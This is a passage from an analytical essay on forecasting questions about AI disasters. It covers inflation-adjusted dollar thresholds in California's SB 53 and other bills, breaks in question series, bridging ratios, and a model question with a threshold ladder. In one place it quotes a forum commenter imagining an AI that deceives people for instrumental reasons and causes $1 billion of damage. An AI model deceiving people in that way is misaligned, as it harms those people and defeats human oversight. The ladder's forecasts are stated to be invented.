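| 25 years | $478 million | 25.7% | 32.0% |

An author can ignore inflation for deadlines of two to five years, because few forecasters could defend the difference between 20% and 21%, and uncertainty about the damage itself will usually matter far more. Over 25 years, the threshold loses more than half its real value, and the forecast rises by 6 to 12 percentage points. With an exponent of 1.5, the two 25-year forecasts would be 34% and 49%.

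An inflation rate of 3% is close to recent experience. The yearly averages in the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index 1913* show that US prices rose 36% between 2015 and 2025, or 3.1% a year, and 87% between 2000 and 2025, or 2.5% a year. Inflation has been higher in the last few years. The rise in the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026) is about 4.1% a year. Even at that rate, a five-year forecast of 20% would rise only to about 21%.

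A forecast for a fixed threshold isn't wrong, since forecasters can allow for inflation, but it is easy to misread. Suppose forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause a $1 billion incident within a year, first in 2026 and again in 2036. With the cyber exponent, inflation alone could raise the forecast from 20% to 24%, and many readers would take the increase as a warning about AI.

### Which legal figures rise with prices?

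The final text of SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million harm figure for inflation every year, along with the $100 million training-cost cutoff that helped determine which models the bill covered. From January 1, 2026, both would have followed California's consumer price index, with each figure rounded to the nearest $100.

Amendments in 2024 added both rules. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, describes and criticises those amendments. The harm figure was already in the bill, but the training-cost cutoff was new. A $10 million cutoff for the cost of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) appears in two neighbouring definitions, but only one has an adjustment rule, so the two figures would have diverged over time.

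SB 53 doesn't index its dollar figures to inflation. In its yearly review, California's Department of Technology can recommend raising the $500 million revenue cutoff that defines a large developer, but the review doesn't cover the $1 billion damage threshold. The legislature could change that threshold through an ordinary amendment, but it would have to change it in two places because the law, in AGORA's copy, defines catastrophic risk separately for developers' duties and for whistleblower protections.

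Nothing in SB 53 explains why Wiener left out the inflation adjustment he had used a year earlier. Consumer prices rose 3.9% between September 2025, when Newsom signed the law, and October 2026, which reduced the $1 billion threshold to about $962 million in September 2025 dollars.

New York's amended RAISE Act also has a fixed $1 billion threshold. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* doesn't mention inflation, but it creates an office that must report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the Act, which could include the harm figures.

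The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on July 23, 2026, comes closer to dealing with inflation. BillTrack50's *US HR9925* (2026) lists it as in committee. The bill copies California's harm figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a Commerce Department official to review the bill's cutoffs for computing power, revenue and spending on AI at least every two years. The official could raise those cutoffs, with inflation as one factor to consider, but could not change the harm figures.

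| Law or bill | Damage that counts as catastrophic | Other dollar cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $500 million, rising with California's consumer prices from 2026 | Training cost rises in the same way |
| SB 53 | $1 billion, fixed | Revenue fixed, but subject to yearly review |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 billion, fixed | Revenue fixed |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 billion, fixed | An official may raise revenue and spending cutoffs |

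The FRONTIER Act accounts for inflation only in the figures that decide which companies it covers. This is understandable, because a company just above a revenue cutoff has new duties and a reason to complain, while a 3% fall in the harm figure's real value doesn't noticeably change anyone's duties. If SB 1047 had become law and prices rose 3% a year, its inflation-adjusted harm figure would have overtaken SB 53's in about 2049.

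### What is a 2021 dollar worth?

Metaculus avoids the drift in its two questions about AI malfunctions by stating their damage thresholds in 2021 dollars. To convert the lower one into current dollars, we can use the US consumer price index. The Idaho Department of Labor's *2026 CPI* (2026), which reprints the official series, gives an average of 270.970 for 2021. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) puts October 2026 at 337.511. The threshold is therefore

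$1 billion × 337.511 ÷ 270.970 = about $1.25 billion

The higher threshold of $200 billion becomes about $249 billion. A malfunction that cost $1.1 billion in October 2026 would fall short of the lower Metaculus threshold, although the same amount of property damage would exceed SB 53's. If inflation runs at 3% a year until the questions close at the end of 2031, the lower Metaculus threshold will rise to about $1.45 billion, while the law's will still be $1 billion unless someone amends it.

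With the cyber exponent, about 18% more incidents would exceed the law's $1 billion threshold in October 2026 than would exceed the Metaculus threshold. If only damage counted, a forecast of 80% for the Metaculus threshold would correspond to about 85% for the law's. The real difference should be smaller because the Metaculus question can also resolve Yes through deaths.

"2021 USD" is also ambiguous because prices rose 7% during 2021. Converting from January dollars gives $1.29 billion, while converting from December dollars gives $1.21 billion. The yearly average is the natural reading, but a careful author would specify it.

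The question by dschwarz and will_aldred about an AI cyberattack had a threshold of $1 billion, with no price year in its title. Prices rose less than 4% between its opening in May 2023 and its close at the end of 2024, so a price year would have made the question longer for almost no benefit.

### The record of billion-dollar weather disasters

American climate researchers have used a $1 billion cutoff for decades, and their experience shows the uses and limits of adjusting it for inflation. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, counted 403 weather and climate disasters between 1980 and 2024 that cost at least $1 billion in 2024 prices. The research group Climate Central took over the record in July 2025. By September 2026 its count, which uses 2026 prices, was 453 (*U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*, 2026).

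Some of the additional 50 disasters may be old ones. Suppose a storm did $400 million of damage in 1990. That comes to $960 million in 2024 prices, so NOAA's final count would have left it out. In October 2026 prices it comes to $1.03 billion, so it would now qualify. *Billion Dollar Disasters on Steroids*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, quotes NOAA's explanation that several old events "inflate" past the line each year.

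Each edition of the record applies the same real threshold to every storm since 1980, so readers can compare the 1990s with the 2020s without mistaking higher prices for worse weather. But the real threshold falls from one edition to the next, because the cutoff is always $1 billion in the latest prices. A rising total across editions therefore partly reflects inflation, as it would in a forecasting question with an unadjusted threshold.

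AEI also argues that NOAA applied the adjustment unevenly. It compared 18 versions of the record from March 2020 to April 2024 and found that losses from disasters in the 1980s had risen by about 18% on average, while losses from 2014 to 2023 had risen by more than 26%. Adjusting only for consumer prices would have raised both by about 21%. AEI couldn't determine why they differed because NOAA hadn't published enough detail about its methods. It also disputed NOAA's explanation of how 30 older disasters were added to the record. If a question writer specifies only "adjusted for inflation", the same kind of dispute could arise when the question is resolved.

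Even a perfect price adjustment would not remove the growth in damage that comes from having more property in harm's way. A hurricane today may hit far more houses than an identical one did on the same stretch of coast in 1980. Reason's *NOAA Billion-Dollar Weather Disasters Are Not Evidence of Climate Change* reports that NOAA called growth in population and material wealth an important cause of the rising costs. NOAA thought climate change was probably contributing too, but Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, argues that the record can't support NOAA's claims about the climate.

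The same thing could happen with AI. As more hospitals, banks and power companies connect AI agents to their systems, an identical fault will do more damage. Whether to adjust for that depends on the purpose of the forecast. Climate researchers want to separate changes in the weather from growth in the number of houses exposed to it. Someone who wants to know how much harm AI will do should probably not adjust for growth in AI use, since greater dependence on AI is part of the danger. But someone who wants to know whether AI systems are becoming safer would be misled by damage figures that include this growth, even in constant dollars.

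An author could instead keep the threshold at a fixed share of the economy. With 3% inflation and 2% real growth, a $1 billion threshold would rise to $1.64 billion in ten years, compared with $1.34 billion if adjusted only for inflation. A fixed share may better measure how badly a loss would hurt the country, but it departs even further from the law's figure.

### Which prices should the threshold follow?

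The consumer price index is an odd choice for adjusting the cost of damage to software and infrastructure. It tracks the prices of what households buy, such as food, clothing, fuel and medical care, and housing makes up about 35% of it. After a cyberattack, a company mostly pays for technicians' time and new equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes an employment cost index, which would suit technicians' pay, and producer price indexes, which would suit transformers and servers. Lost data is harder to match to an index. Restoring it from a backup is again mostly a labour cost, but if the data was a trade secret that a competitor now has, there may be no price to track.

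Prices for different goods can move in opposite directions. In the year to October 2026, gasoline rose 37.4% while used cars and trucks fell 3.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The contrast can be even greater for computing. In 2024, thezvi expected the cost of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million that year. SB 1047 would then have raised its training-cost cutoff in line with consumer prices while computing was getting cheaper.

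For most questions, the choice of index matters little. Suppose a specialised index rises one percentage point a year faster than consumer prices. After five years the two thresholds differ by 5%. With the cyber exponent, a 20% forecast for the higher threshold then corresponds to 20.7% for the lower one. Damage estimates are rarely accurate to within 5%, and experts disagree about which losses to include. Pielke, in *Billion Dollar Disasters*, objects that NOAA treated business interruption as a direct cost of a storm, when insurance regulators class it as indirect. That choice could change a total by much more than 5%.

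The consumer price index is therefore good enough, and it is the one that most people can find and check. The unadjusted version for all urban consumers is slightly better because it is final when it comes out. The bureau revises its seasonally adjusted figures for up to five years and advises against using them in contracts that adjust payments for inflation. Yearly averages are safer than single months, which can be missing. The bureau collected no survey data in October 2025, during a lapse in government funding, and never published an index for that month, so a question could not use it as the starting point for a conversion.

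### Following the law or keeping the meaning

Inflation reduces the real amount of damage needed to reach a fixed dollar threshold. A forecasting question can avoid this by using constant dollars, but its threshold will then differ from the law's. Suppose an AI agent destroys $1.2 billion worth of property in 2036, after ten years of 3% annual inflation. If SB 53's threshold is still $1 billion, the damage exceeds it, and a question that uses the same nominal figure resolves Yes. A question that requires $1 billion in 2026 dollars resolves No, because that amount equals $1.34 billion in 2036 dollars.

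A legislator who wants to know whether AI will cause what California calls catastrophic damage needs a question in nominal dollars, while a researcher comparing the danger in 2036 with that in 2026 needs constant dollars. If the deadline is only a few years away, both versions will nearly always have the same answer, so the question writer may as well use the law's figure unchanged.

Constant dollars are usually the better choice for distant deadlines such as 2050. Nominal dollars distort the forecast most over such a long period, and they are also least likely to match the law, since the legislature has 24 years to amend or repeal it. Even a new national law might keep the $1 billion figure, as the FRONTIER Act shows, but counting on any figure to last that long is risky.

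The casualty threshold needs no such adjustment because inflation doesn't affect a number of people. The damage threshold therefore falls in real terms while the casualty threshold stays the same. SB 53 now implies $20 million of damage per casualty. After 25 years of 3% inflation, that amount will be worth about $9.6 million in today's money, and more incidents will qualify through damage alone.

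Manifold's $1 billion question counts each death as $10 million. Both figures are fixed, so 100 deaths will always be enough, but inflation will make the threshold easier to reach through damage.

Inflation matters less when a question relies more on deaths. LEAP's question runs to the end of 2050, and if its $100 billion threshold is in nominal dollars, 3% inflation would cut it to about $48 billion in today's money. But damage will rarely decide that question, because 50 deaths are enough, so inflation would probably change the forecast much less than it lowers the real dollar threshold.

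## What happens to older question series when the threshold changes?

When an author changes a question's threshold, readers can no longer compare the new forecasts directly with the old ones. Statisticians call this a break in series. Forecasters were asking about AI disasters years before any legislature defined one, so adopting SB 53's figures often means giving up a direct comparison with an older question.

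### Thresholds that came before the laws

The Ragnarök questions on Metaculus, which began in October 2018, are one of the oldest series. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) asked about a fall of that size during any period of five years. A companion question, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), asks whether such a catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure. Multiplying the two forecasts gives a rough probability of an AI catastrophe this century. In October 2024 they were 30% and 37%, which gives about 11%. More recent forecasts of 35% and 30% give almost the same result.

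In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute chose a similar threshold for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that a catastrophe had to kill at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

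Births continue during a disaster, so the population can fall by less than the number of people killed. Suppose a disaster kills 850 million people, slightly more than 10% of the world, evenly over five years. The population otherwise grows by roughly 70 million a year, so it would fall by only about 500 million, or 6%. The disaster would meet the tournament's definition but not the Ragnarök one.

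Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the tournament's median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The domain experts' median for an AI catastrophe alone was 12%. In 2026, LEAP asked about deaths on the same scale. Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's median expert gives 15% for any cause and 10% for AI if AI progresses rapidly by 2030. If progress is slow, the figure for AI is 2%. The lower figures don't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried since 2022, because the tournament drew its experts from several fields and didn't tie its headline forecasts to a particular speed of AI progress. To compare forecasts over time, the people and the conditions have to match as well as the threshold.

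The much lower threshold in Metaculus' malfunction questions is also older than the laws. In August 2021, three years before SB 1047 passed the legislature, someone posted *What could small scale disasters from AI look like* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. The post included a draft question on whether an event precipitated by AI would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage (in 2021 dollars) by 2032. The poster wanted help making the question clear, and examples of small disasters that might work as a "fire alarm" for larger ones.

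One commenter brought up MCAS, the flight-control software blamed for two fatal Boeing crashes. The commenter didn't think MCAS was AI, but asked how much AI a similar system would need before its crashes counted. They suggested separating cases where the AI proves untrustworthy from cases where it works reasonably well but people use it badly. The live question similarly requires a malfunction and, according to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, excludes disasters caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system.

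Zac Hatfield-Dodds replied that such events are smoke at best, not fire alarms, because people can always argue about what smoke means. Another commenter, niplav, proposed counting AI systems that addict people, perhaps by measuring screen time. The draft's author answered that screen time can rise for other reasons, and that people would probably dispute whether more of it is bad. The last commenter thought it would be "rather too late to learn our lesson" if an AI deceived people for instrumental reasons and did $1 billion of damage.

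None of them asked why the cutoff was 100 deaths or $1 billion. The older threshold therefore seems to have no better public justification than the one California chose four years later. The case for keeping the older threshold depends on the forecasts people have made with it since.

### What a stable threshold makes possible

If the criteria stay the same, a change in the forecast can show that opinion has moved. Take the 15-point rise in Metaculus' forecast for a malfunction with 1,000 deaths. Over the same period the deadline came 13 months closer, which should have lowered the forecast if nothing else had changed. To allow for this, we can convert each forecast into expected events per remaining year:

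October 2024: −ln(1 − 0.25) ÷ 7.2 years = 0.040 a year

November 2025: −ln(1 − 0.40) ÷ 6.1 years = 0.084 a year

The yearly rate implied by the forecasts roughly doubled. If Metaculus had switched to a threshold of 50 casualties in early 2025, anyone comparing the forecasts would have had to guess how much of the rise came from the new criteria.

A forecast can change significantly without anything important having happened, although *Probability of AI-caused disaster* says that such a change implies an important event. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Tamay asked whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. The forecast was 68% in October 2024 and 22% in August 2025, and Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) showed it back up at 30% later in 2025. The threshold stayed the same, but the number of forecasters rose from 226 to 309, and the new forecasters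 may already have held different views.

Asking the same people the same question twice largely solves this problem. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact on society by 2040. Answers were on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. A change in the wording could easily have hidden such small movements. Repeated questions can also show that opinion is steady. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers gave very similar answers in 2022 and 2023 to two questions about extinction.

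By contrast, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers adapted one of those survey questions for an audience at Harvard. They added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses and offered ranges of probability instead of letting people give any number. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, while the AI researchers' median had been 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk and answered more than two years after the AI researchers did, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the wording.

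Even the format of the answer can change people's estimates. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that, in a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages.

### What resolved questions can show

A continuing series also accumulates resolved questions, which people can use to check how accurate the forecasts were. The question from dschwarz and will_aldred about a $1 billion AI cyberattack on infrastructure is one of the few AI disaster questions to have resolved. Its 84 forecasters put the chance of such an attack at about 1%, and the question resolved No.

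That was a good forecast, but it is very little evidence that the forecasters were good. Suppose one person had said 1% and another 10%. The first expected a No with 99% probability and the second with 90%, so a No favours the first by only

0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1 to 1

The evidence would favour the first person by 20 to 1 only after 32 independent questions like this had all resolved No. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) also resolved No. Its 132 forecasters had given a 0.4% chance to a major cyberattack before 2025 that used a language model in some important way. But the two questions aren't independent, since both depended on how useful AI was to hackers in the same period.

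The tournament has more resolved questions, 38 out of 172, and they show a similar problem. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasters did much worse on AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it achieved in July 2025.

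People who did better on the resolved questions didn't hold noticeably different views about risks by 2100. So a good record on questions with thresholds of 50 or 100 deaths may not show whose forecast to trust for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, but the Ragnarök questions are due to resolve around 2100, too late to help anyone choose between today's forecasters.

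Past events also provide a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The infrastructure question covered about 19 months without a qualifying event. That is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as

−ln(0.05) ÷ 1.6 years = about 1.9 events a year

We can learn almost nothing about the base rate from a single question that covers a short period, and we would learn more from a longer run of questions with the same threshold. But keeping the same threshold matters less for base rates than for forecasts. If someone has recorded the deaths and damage in each incident, anyone can recount the incidents with a new threshold, as the keepers of the weather disaster record do each year. Forecasts can't be redone this way, because we can't now collect the probability that forecasters in 2021 would have given for 50 casualties.

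### Did the danger rise, or did the bar fall?

Suppose an author closes a question on whether an AI incident will kill at least 100 people before 2035, when the forecast is 30%. Six months later, the author opens a new question with the same deadline but SB 53's casualty threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The forecast on the new question starts at 42%. To keep the example simple, neither question counts damage.

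A headline might report that the risk of an AI disaster had risen by 12 points. A reader can check this by converting the old question's 30% forecast to the new threshold, which gives the forecast the new question should have opened with if the danger hadn't changed. The conversion depends on the tail exponent and on how many people are seriously injured for each death.

| Assumption | Forecast if the danger hasn't changed | What 42% would mean |
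|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.5, deaths only | 40% | Slightly more danger |
| Exponent 0.93, deaths only | 49% | Less danger |
| Exponent 1.4, deaths only | 61% | Much less danger |
| Exponent 0.5, three serious injuries per death | 64% | Much less danger |

The first exponent is implied by Metaculus' two malfunction questions, and the next two come from international terrorist attacks and all terrorist attacks. In the last row, 50 casualties correspond to only 12 or 13 deaths, so the new threshold is about an eighth of the old one. On three of the four assumptions, the forecasters became less worried even though the published number went up. But the formula gives an upper limit for the effect of a lower threshold, because it ignores uncertainty about the rate. The forecasters may therefore have become more worried, and the reader can't tell which way their views changed.

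A break in a series can also hide a real change. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Caution on Assessing Trends in Causes of Death* warns that a new system for classifying deaths may create misleading differences in some trends and mask real changes in others. The same could happen with forecasts. If the danger from AI doubled while an author doubled the threshold, and the tail exponent was 1, the forecast would stay at 30%.

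### Running both questions for a while

Government statisticians deal with breaks by using the old and new measures side by side. Rand, Lynch and Cantor, in *Criminal Victimization, 1973-95*, describe how this worked when the US Bureau of Justice Statistics redesigned its national crime survey. For 18 months from January 1992, half the sample answered the old questions and half answered new ones that did more to jog people's memories. In 1992 the old version found 32.1 violent crimes per 1,000 people aged 12 or older, while the new one found 47.8. The bridging ratio was

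47.8 ÷ 32.1 = 1.49

Without the overlap, readers of the published rates might have thought that violent crime had risen by half. ICPSR's *NCVS Resource Guide* explains that some of the difference comes from the survey's procedures rather than from what happened to victims. To make older years comparable, the statisticians calculated a ratio for each type of crime and multiplied the old rates by it wherever the two versions differed significantly. This raised the old rates but did not alter their year-to-year percentage changes.

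Health statisticians can compare definitions more cleanly because they can classify the same deaths twice. They did this when the international cause-of-death codes moved from the ninth to the tenth revision. The ratio of deaths under the new codes to deaths under the old was 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia, 1.58 for Alzheimer's disease and almost exactly 1 for homicide, according to CDC's *Comparability ratio*. The nearest equivalent in forecasting is to have the same people answer both questions on the same day. If the questions are only posted on the same website, different people may answer each one, and the ratio between the forecasts will then partly reflect differences between the two groups.

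Dividing one probability by another doesn't work well for forecasts. If the same people give 30% to the old question and 42% to the new one, the new forecast is 1.4 times the old. But if the old forecast later rose to 80%, multiplying by 1.4 would give 112%. It is better to convert to expected events first:

Bridging ratio = ln(1 − 0.42) ÷ ln(1 − 0.30) = 1.53

An old forecast of 80% then corresponds to a new one of 91%. The ratio also works in the other direction. Suppose the author closes the old question, and a year later the new one stands at 50%. On the old criteria that would be

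1 − (1 − 0.50)^(1/1.53) = 36%

so the forecast has risen from 30% to about 36%, and the reader no longer has to guess an exponent.

But the ratio can change after the overlap ends if the mix of events changes. For the crime survey, *Effects of the Redesign on Victimization Estimates* (Kindermann, Lynch and Cantor, 1997) found ratios of 1.03 for robbery, 1.75 for simple assault (an attack without a weapon and with at most minor injury) and 2.57 for rape. It suggests that the new prompts mostly helped people report events that don't fit the popular idea of a crime, such as violence by someone they know. Because these ratios differ, the ratio of 1.49 for all violent crime depends on the mix of crimes in 1992. If simple assaults had been half as common that year, it would have been about 1.40 with the same questions.

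Rand and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test whether the redesign would have had the same effect in the 1970s, because nobody used the new procedures then. For reasons like this, they published the adjusted rates only as graphs and electronic worksheets, not in their tables.

The mix of AI dangers could change much faster than the mix of crimes. Suppose that during the overlap, forecasters mostly expect plane crashes, which often kill nearly everyone on board. Two-thirds of the incidents that meet the 50-casualty threshold would also meet the 100-death threshold, so the ratio is 1.5. Two years later, forecasters are more worried about chemical attacks that injure hundreds and kill a few. Now only a third of the incidents would meet both thresholds, so the ratio is 3. If forecasters put the new question at 60%, the outdated ratio converts that to 46% on the old criteria, but the correct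 figure is 26%. An author could catch this error by reopening the old question to the same forecasters for a few weeks every year or two.

An overlap also needs enough forecasters to produce a meaningful ratio. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a group of Manifold questions about AI death tolls, most of which had fewer than 15 traders. At one point the price was 55% for at least 1,000 deaths and 56% for at least 10,000, although the higher toll can't be more likely than the lower one. A ratio based on prices like these would be mostly noise.

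### Should an old threshold bind new work?

People who want to use the legal figure could reply that nobody should keep a poor threshold just because it is old. The crime survey supports this argument. Its statisticians accepted a break in the series after almost 20 years because the old questions missed too many crimes. The estimated rate of rape was 157% higher with the new questions, and keeping the old ones would have continued the undercount.

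But the crime survey's new questions measured much the same thing better. Lowering a threshold from 100 deaths to 50 changes what the question measures, probably without improving it. The reply is more convincing when the old criteria leave out harm that readers care about, such as serious injuries, or when there is little history to lose. A question with a dozen forecasters and no resolved predecessors would lose almost nothing by changing, while the 2021 malfunction threshold already has years of forecasts.

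Question writers can often keep the old threshold and add the new one. Metaculus' malfunction questions run until the end of 2031 regardless of what California does, so a writer can open a separate question that uses SB 53's figures. Dropping the old threshold makes more sense for an expert panel, where each extra question takes up respondents' time.

The legal figure can also change after a question series adopts it, as the amendments in California and New York show. If a question had opened on July 1, 2025, asking only about "catastrophic harm as defined in SB 53", its threshold would have fallen from more than 100 casualties to more than 50 by the end of that month. Forecasts made before and after the change would have been about different events.

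A question should state the figures and name the version of the law they come from, such as "more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, under SB 53 as signed on September 29, 2025". If the legislature later raises the figure to 200, the question will still use 50. Its author can then open a second question with a threshold of 200 and ask the same forecasters to answer both.

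## How can a question use the legal figure and limit the costs?

Forecasters can use SB 53's figures in at least four ways. The simplest way is to copy a figure into a single question. The others add questions around it or replace it with a forecast of how large the worst incident will be.

| Design | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The legal figure alone | One probability at a threshold officials recognise | Information about other sizes, and any link to older forecasts |
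| The legal figure beside an older one | The above, plus the older series and a way to convert between the two | Some of the forecasters' time, and most information about very large disasters |
| A threshold ladder | Probabilities at several sizes, one of them the legal figure | Forecasters' attention, which is spread over questions that can contradict each other |
| A forecast of the size of the largest event | A probability at any threshold | Simplicity, both for the forecasters and for whoever resolves the question |

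The second design takes very little extra effort if the older question is still open, as Metaculus' malfunction questions are. It also supplies a bridging ratio if the same people answer both questions. The two questions should have the same deadline.

A threshold ladder is a group of questions that are identical except for rising thresholds. Forecasters already use the format for other subjects. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned, asks in what year a model will first reach 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the maximum score on a reasoning test.

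The last design has to ask about the largest incident, because a total would include many small ones. At least one incident exceeds a threshold x exactly when the largest incident does, so

P(largest incident > x) = P(at least one incident > x)

and a reader can get the exceedance probability for any threshold from a single forecast.

### A model question

The first three designs all need a well-written question at the legal threshold. This question uses SB 53's numbers, unit and single-incident rule but leaves out the law's list of conduct and computing cutoff.

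> **Will a single AI incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, before January 1, 2032?**
>
> This question resolves Yes if an incident that meets either threshold begins after the question opens and before January 1, 2032 (UTC).
>
> 1. An official investigation, a court or at least three major news organisations must report that an AI system materially contributed to the harm.
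> 2. An injury is serious if it puts the person in hospital for at least 24 hours or causes a permanent disability. Each person counts once.
> 3. Harm from the same attack or malfunction counts as one incident if it begins within one 30-day period.
> 4. Property can be tangible or intangible. Damage includes the cost of repairing or replacing equipment, software and data, including labour, and the value of stolen or extorted money and trade secrets. It excludes lost equity value, lost sales, lost wages, medical bills and legal costs.
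> 5. Amounts are in nominal US dollars.
> 6. The question uses the latest government figure for the whole incident available 12 months after the incident began. If there is none, it uses the median of the latest estimates from insurers, insurance analysts and research organisations. A damage estimate counts only if it states the losses in rule 4 separately from other losses.
> 7. If an estimate is a range, its midpoint counts. An incident does not meet a threshold if the result is exactly 50 people or exactly $1 billion, or if nobody has published a usable estimate.
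> 8. The thresholds come from California's SB 53 (Chapter 138), as approved on September 29, 2025. Later changes to the law do not affect this question.

Most of these choices follow the law. Where the law doesn't specify an answer, the question writer has to choose a rule that a stranger could apply in 2032.

| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Casualties instead of deaths | SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths. |
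| 24 hours in hospital | SB 53 doesn't define serious injury, and hospitals record how long patients stay. |
| "More than" | This is the law's wording. |
| A 30-day period | A computer worm needs time to spread, but a fault that kills someone every few days for months isn't what most people mean by one incident. |
| Property losses only | SB 53 covers damage to property, and theft and extortion are on its list of conduct, so money lost that way should count. |
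| Nominal dollars | They match the law, and inflation matters little over five years. |
| Government figures first | A government usually has better access to the facts than an insurer and less reason to favour one total. |
| Midpoints | A resolver can calculate one in seconds, even when the range straddles the threshold. |
| A dated legal text | An amendment then can't change what people have already forecast. |

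The chapter number and date in rule 8 are from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Rule 6 adapts the wording of Manifold's *AI safety activist causes significant AI catastrophe to slow capabilities development?*, which accepts estimates of direct losses from governments or from widely recognised insurance and analytics sources. It also allows up to 12 months for evidence to appear, which is useful because early estimates change, as the estimate for the CDK attack did within days. SB 53 exempts developers' own incident reports, which would otherwise be an obvious source, from California's public records law, according to the text in AGORA.

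Under these rules, the attack on a power grid with eight deaths and 60 serious injuries resolves the question Yes. The taxi fault that causes four fatal crashes a week doesn't, because only about 17 people die in any 30 days. The two ranges for CrowdStrike's insured losses have midpoints of $950 million and $810 million, so if they had been estimates of property damage, the answer would be No. That answer could be wrong, since the true figure might be in the upper part of both ranges. But without the midpoint rule, Metaculus might have to resolve the question as Ambiguous, as it does when the facts are too uncertain, and no forecaster would get a score.

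Applying Rule 6 could easily take a resolver longer than the 15 minutes Metaculus normally allows. Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to decide the outcome, for questions it considers potentially among the most important 1% on the site. A question about an AI catastrophe is a reasonable candidate. Metaculus doesn't let question writers give themselves this authority.

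### The ladder around it

A ladder for this question needs separate rungs for the number of people harmed and for the dollars of damage. If each rung combined the two, as the model question does, readers couldn't tell whether forecasters expected injuries or damage. The forecasts in this table are invented.

| People killed or seriously injured | Forecast | Property damage | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
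| More than 10 | 50% | More than $100 million | 45% |
| **More than 50** | 30% | **More than $1 billion** | 25% |
| More than 500 | 10% | More than $10 billion | 10% |
| More than 5,000 | 4% | More than $100 billion | 4% |

The lowest rungs are there partly to give forecasters a track record, since they are likely to resolve Yes sooner. The highest dollar rung matches the amount in the LEAP and MIT thresholds, and the highest casualty rung is roughly the low end of OpenAI's "thousands". All eight rungs use the model question's rules and deadline.

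The model question stays in the group as a ninth question, because the separate rungs don't determine its answer. With 30% for people and 25% for dollars, the chance of meeting at least one threshold could be as low as 30%, if the damage threshold is only ever met in futures where the casualty threshold is too. It could be as high as 55%, if the two never happen in the same future. Suppose forecasters give the model question 42%. The chance that both thresholds are met by the deadline is then

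30% + 25% − 42% = 13%

### Reading off a new legal figure

The ladder is most useful if the law changes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that US governance of advanced AI shouldn't end with this law, and notes that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the state to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards. An amendment could leave the harm figures unchanged, but a question that runs until 2032 has to allow for the possibility that they will change.

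Suppose the legislature raises the casualty figure from 50 to 200. No rung asks about 200, but the rungs on either side do most of the work. Since a larger disaster can't be more likely than a smaller one, the forecast for 200 must lie between 10% and 30%. To narrow it down, a reader can convert both forecasts to expected events and assume a power law between them:

At 50 people: −ln(1 − 0.30) = 0.357

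At 500 people: −ln(1 − 0.10) = 0.105

Tail exponent: ln(0.357 ÷ 0.105) ÷ ln(500 ÷ 50) = 0.53

At 200 people: 0.357 ÷ 4^0.53 = 0.171, which is a probability of about 16%

A reader who had only the forecast at 50 would have to take an exponent from another source. The exponents of 0.5 and 1.4 used earlier would give 16% and 5%. The ladder replaces that guess with an estimate based on what these forecasters seem to believe about AI.

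The combined question also needs an assumption about the overlap between casualties and damage. In the example, 13 of the 30 percentage points for casualties overlap with damage, or 43%. If that share stays the same, the new combined forecast is 16% + 25% − (43% × 16%), or about 34%. The share is probably somewhat higher for larger disasters, which would lower the combined forecast.

Interpolation helps only if a new law changes the number but still counts the same harms. If the law counted only deaths, the forecasts in this ladder wouldn't show how many of the casualties forecasters expect to die. Interpolation also works badly above the highest threshold, where there is no second forecast to bound the estimate.

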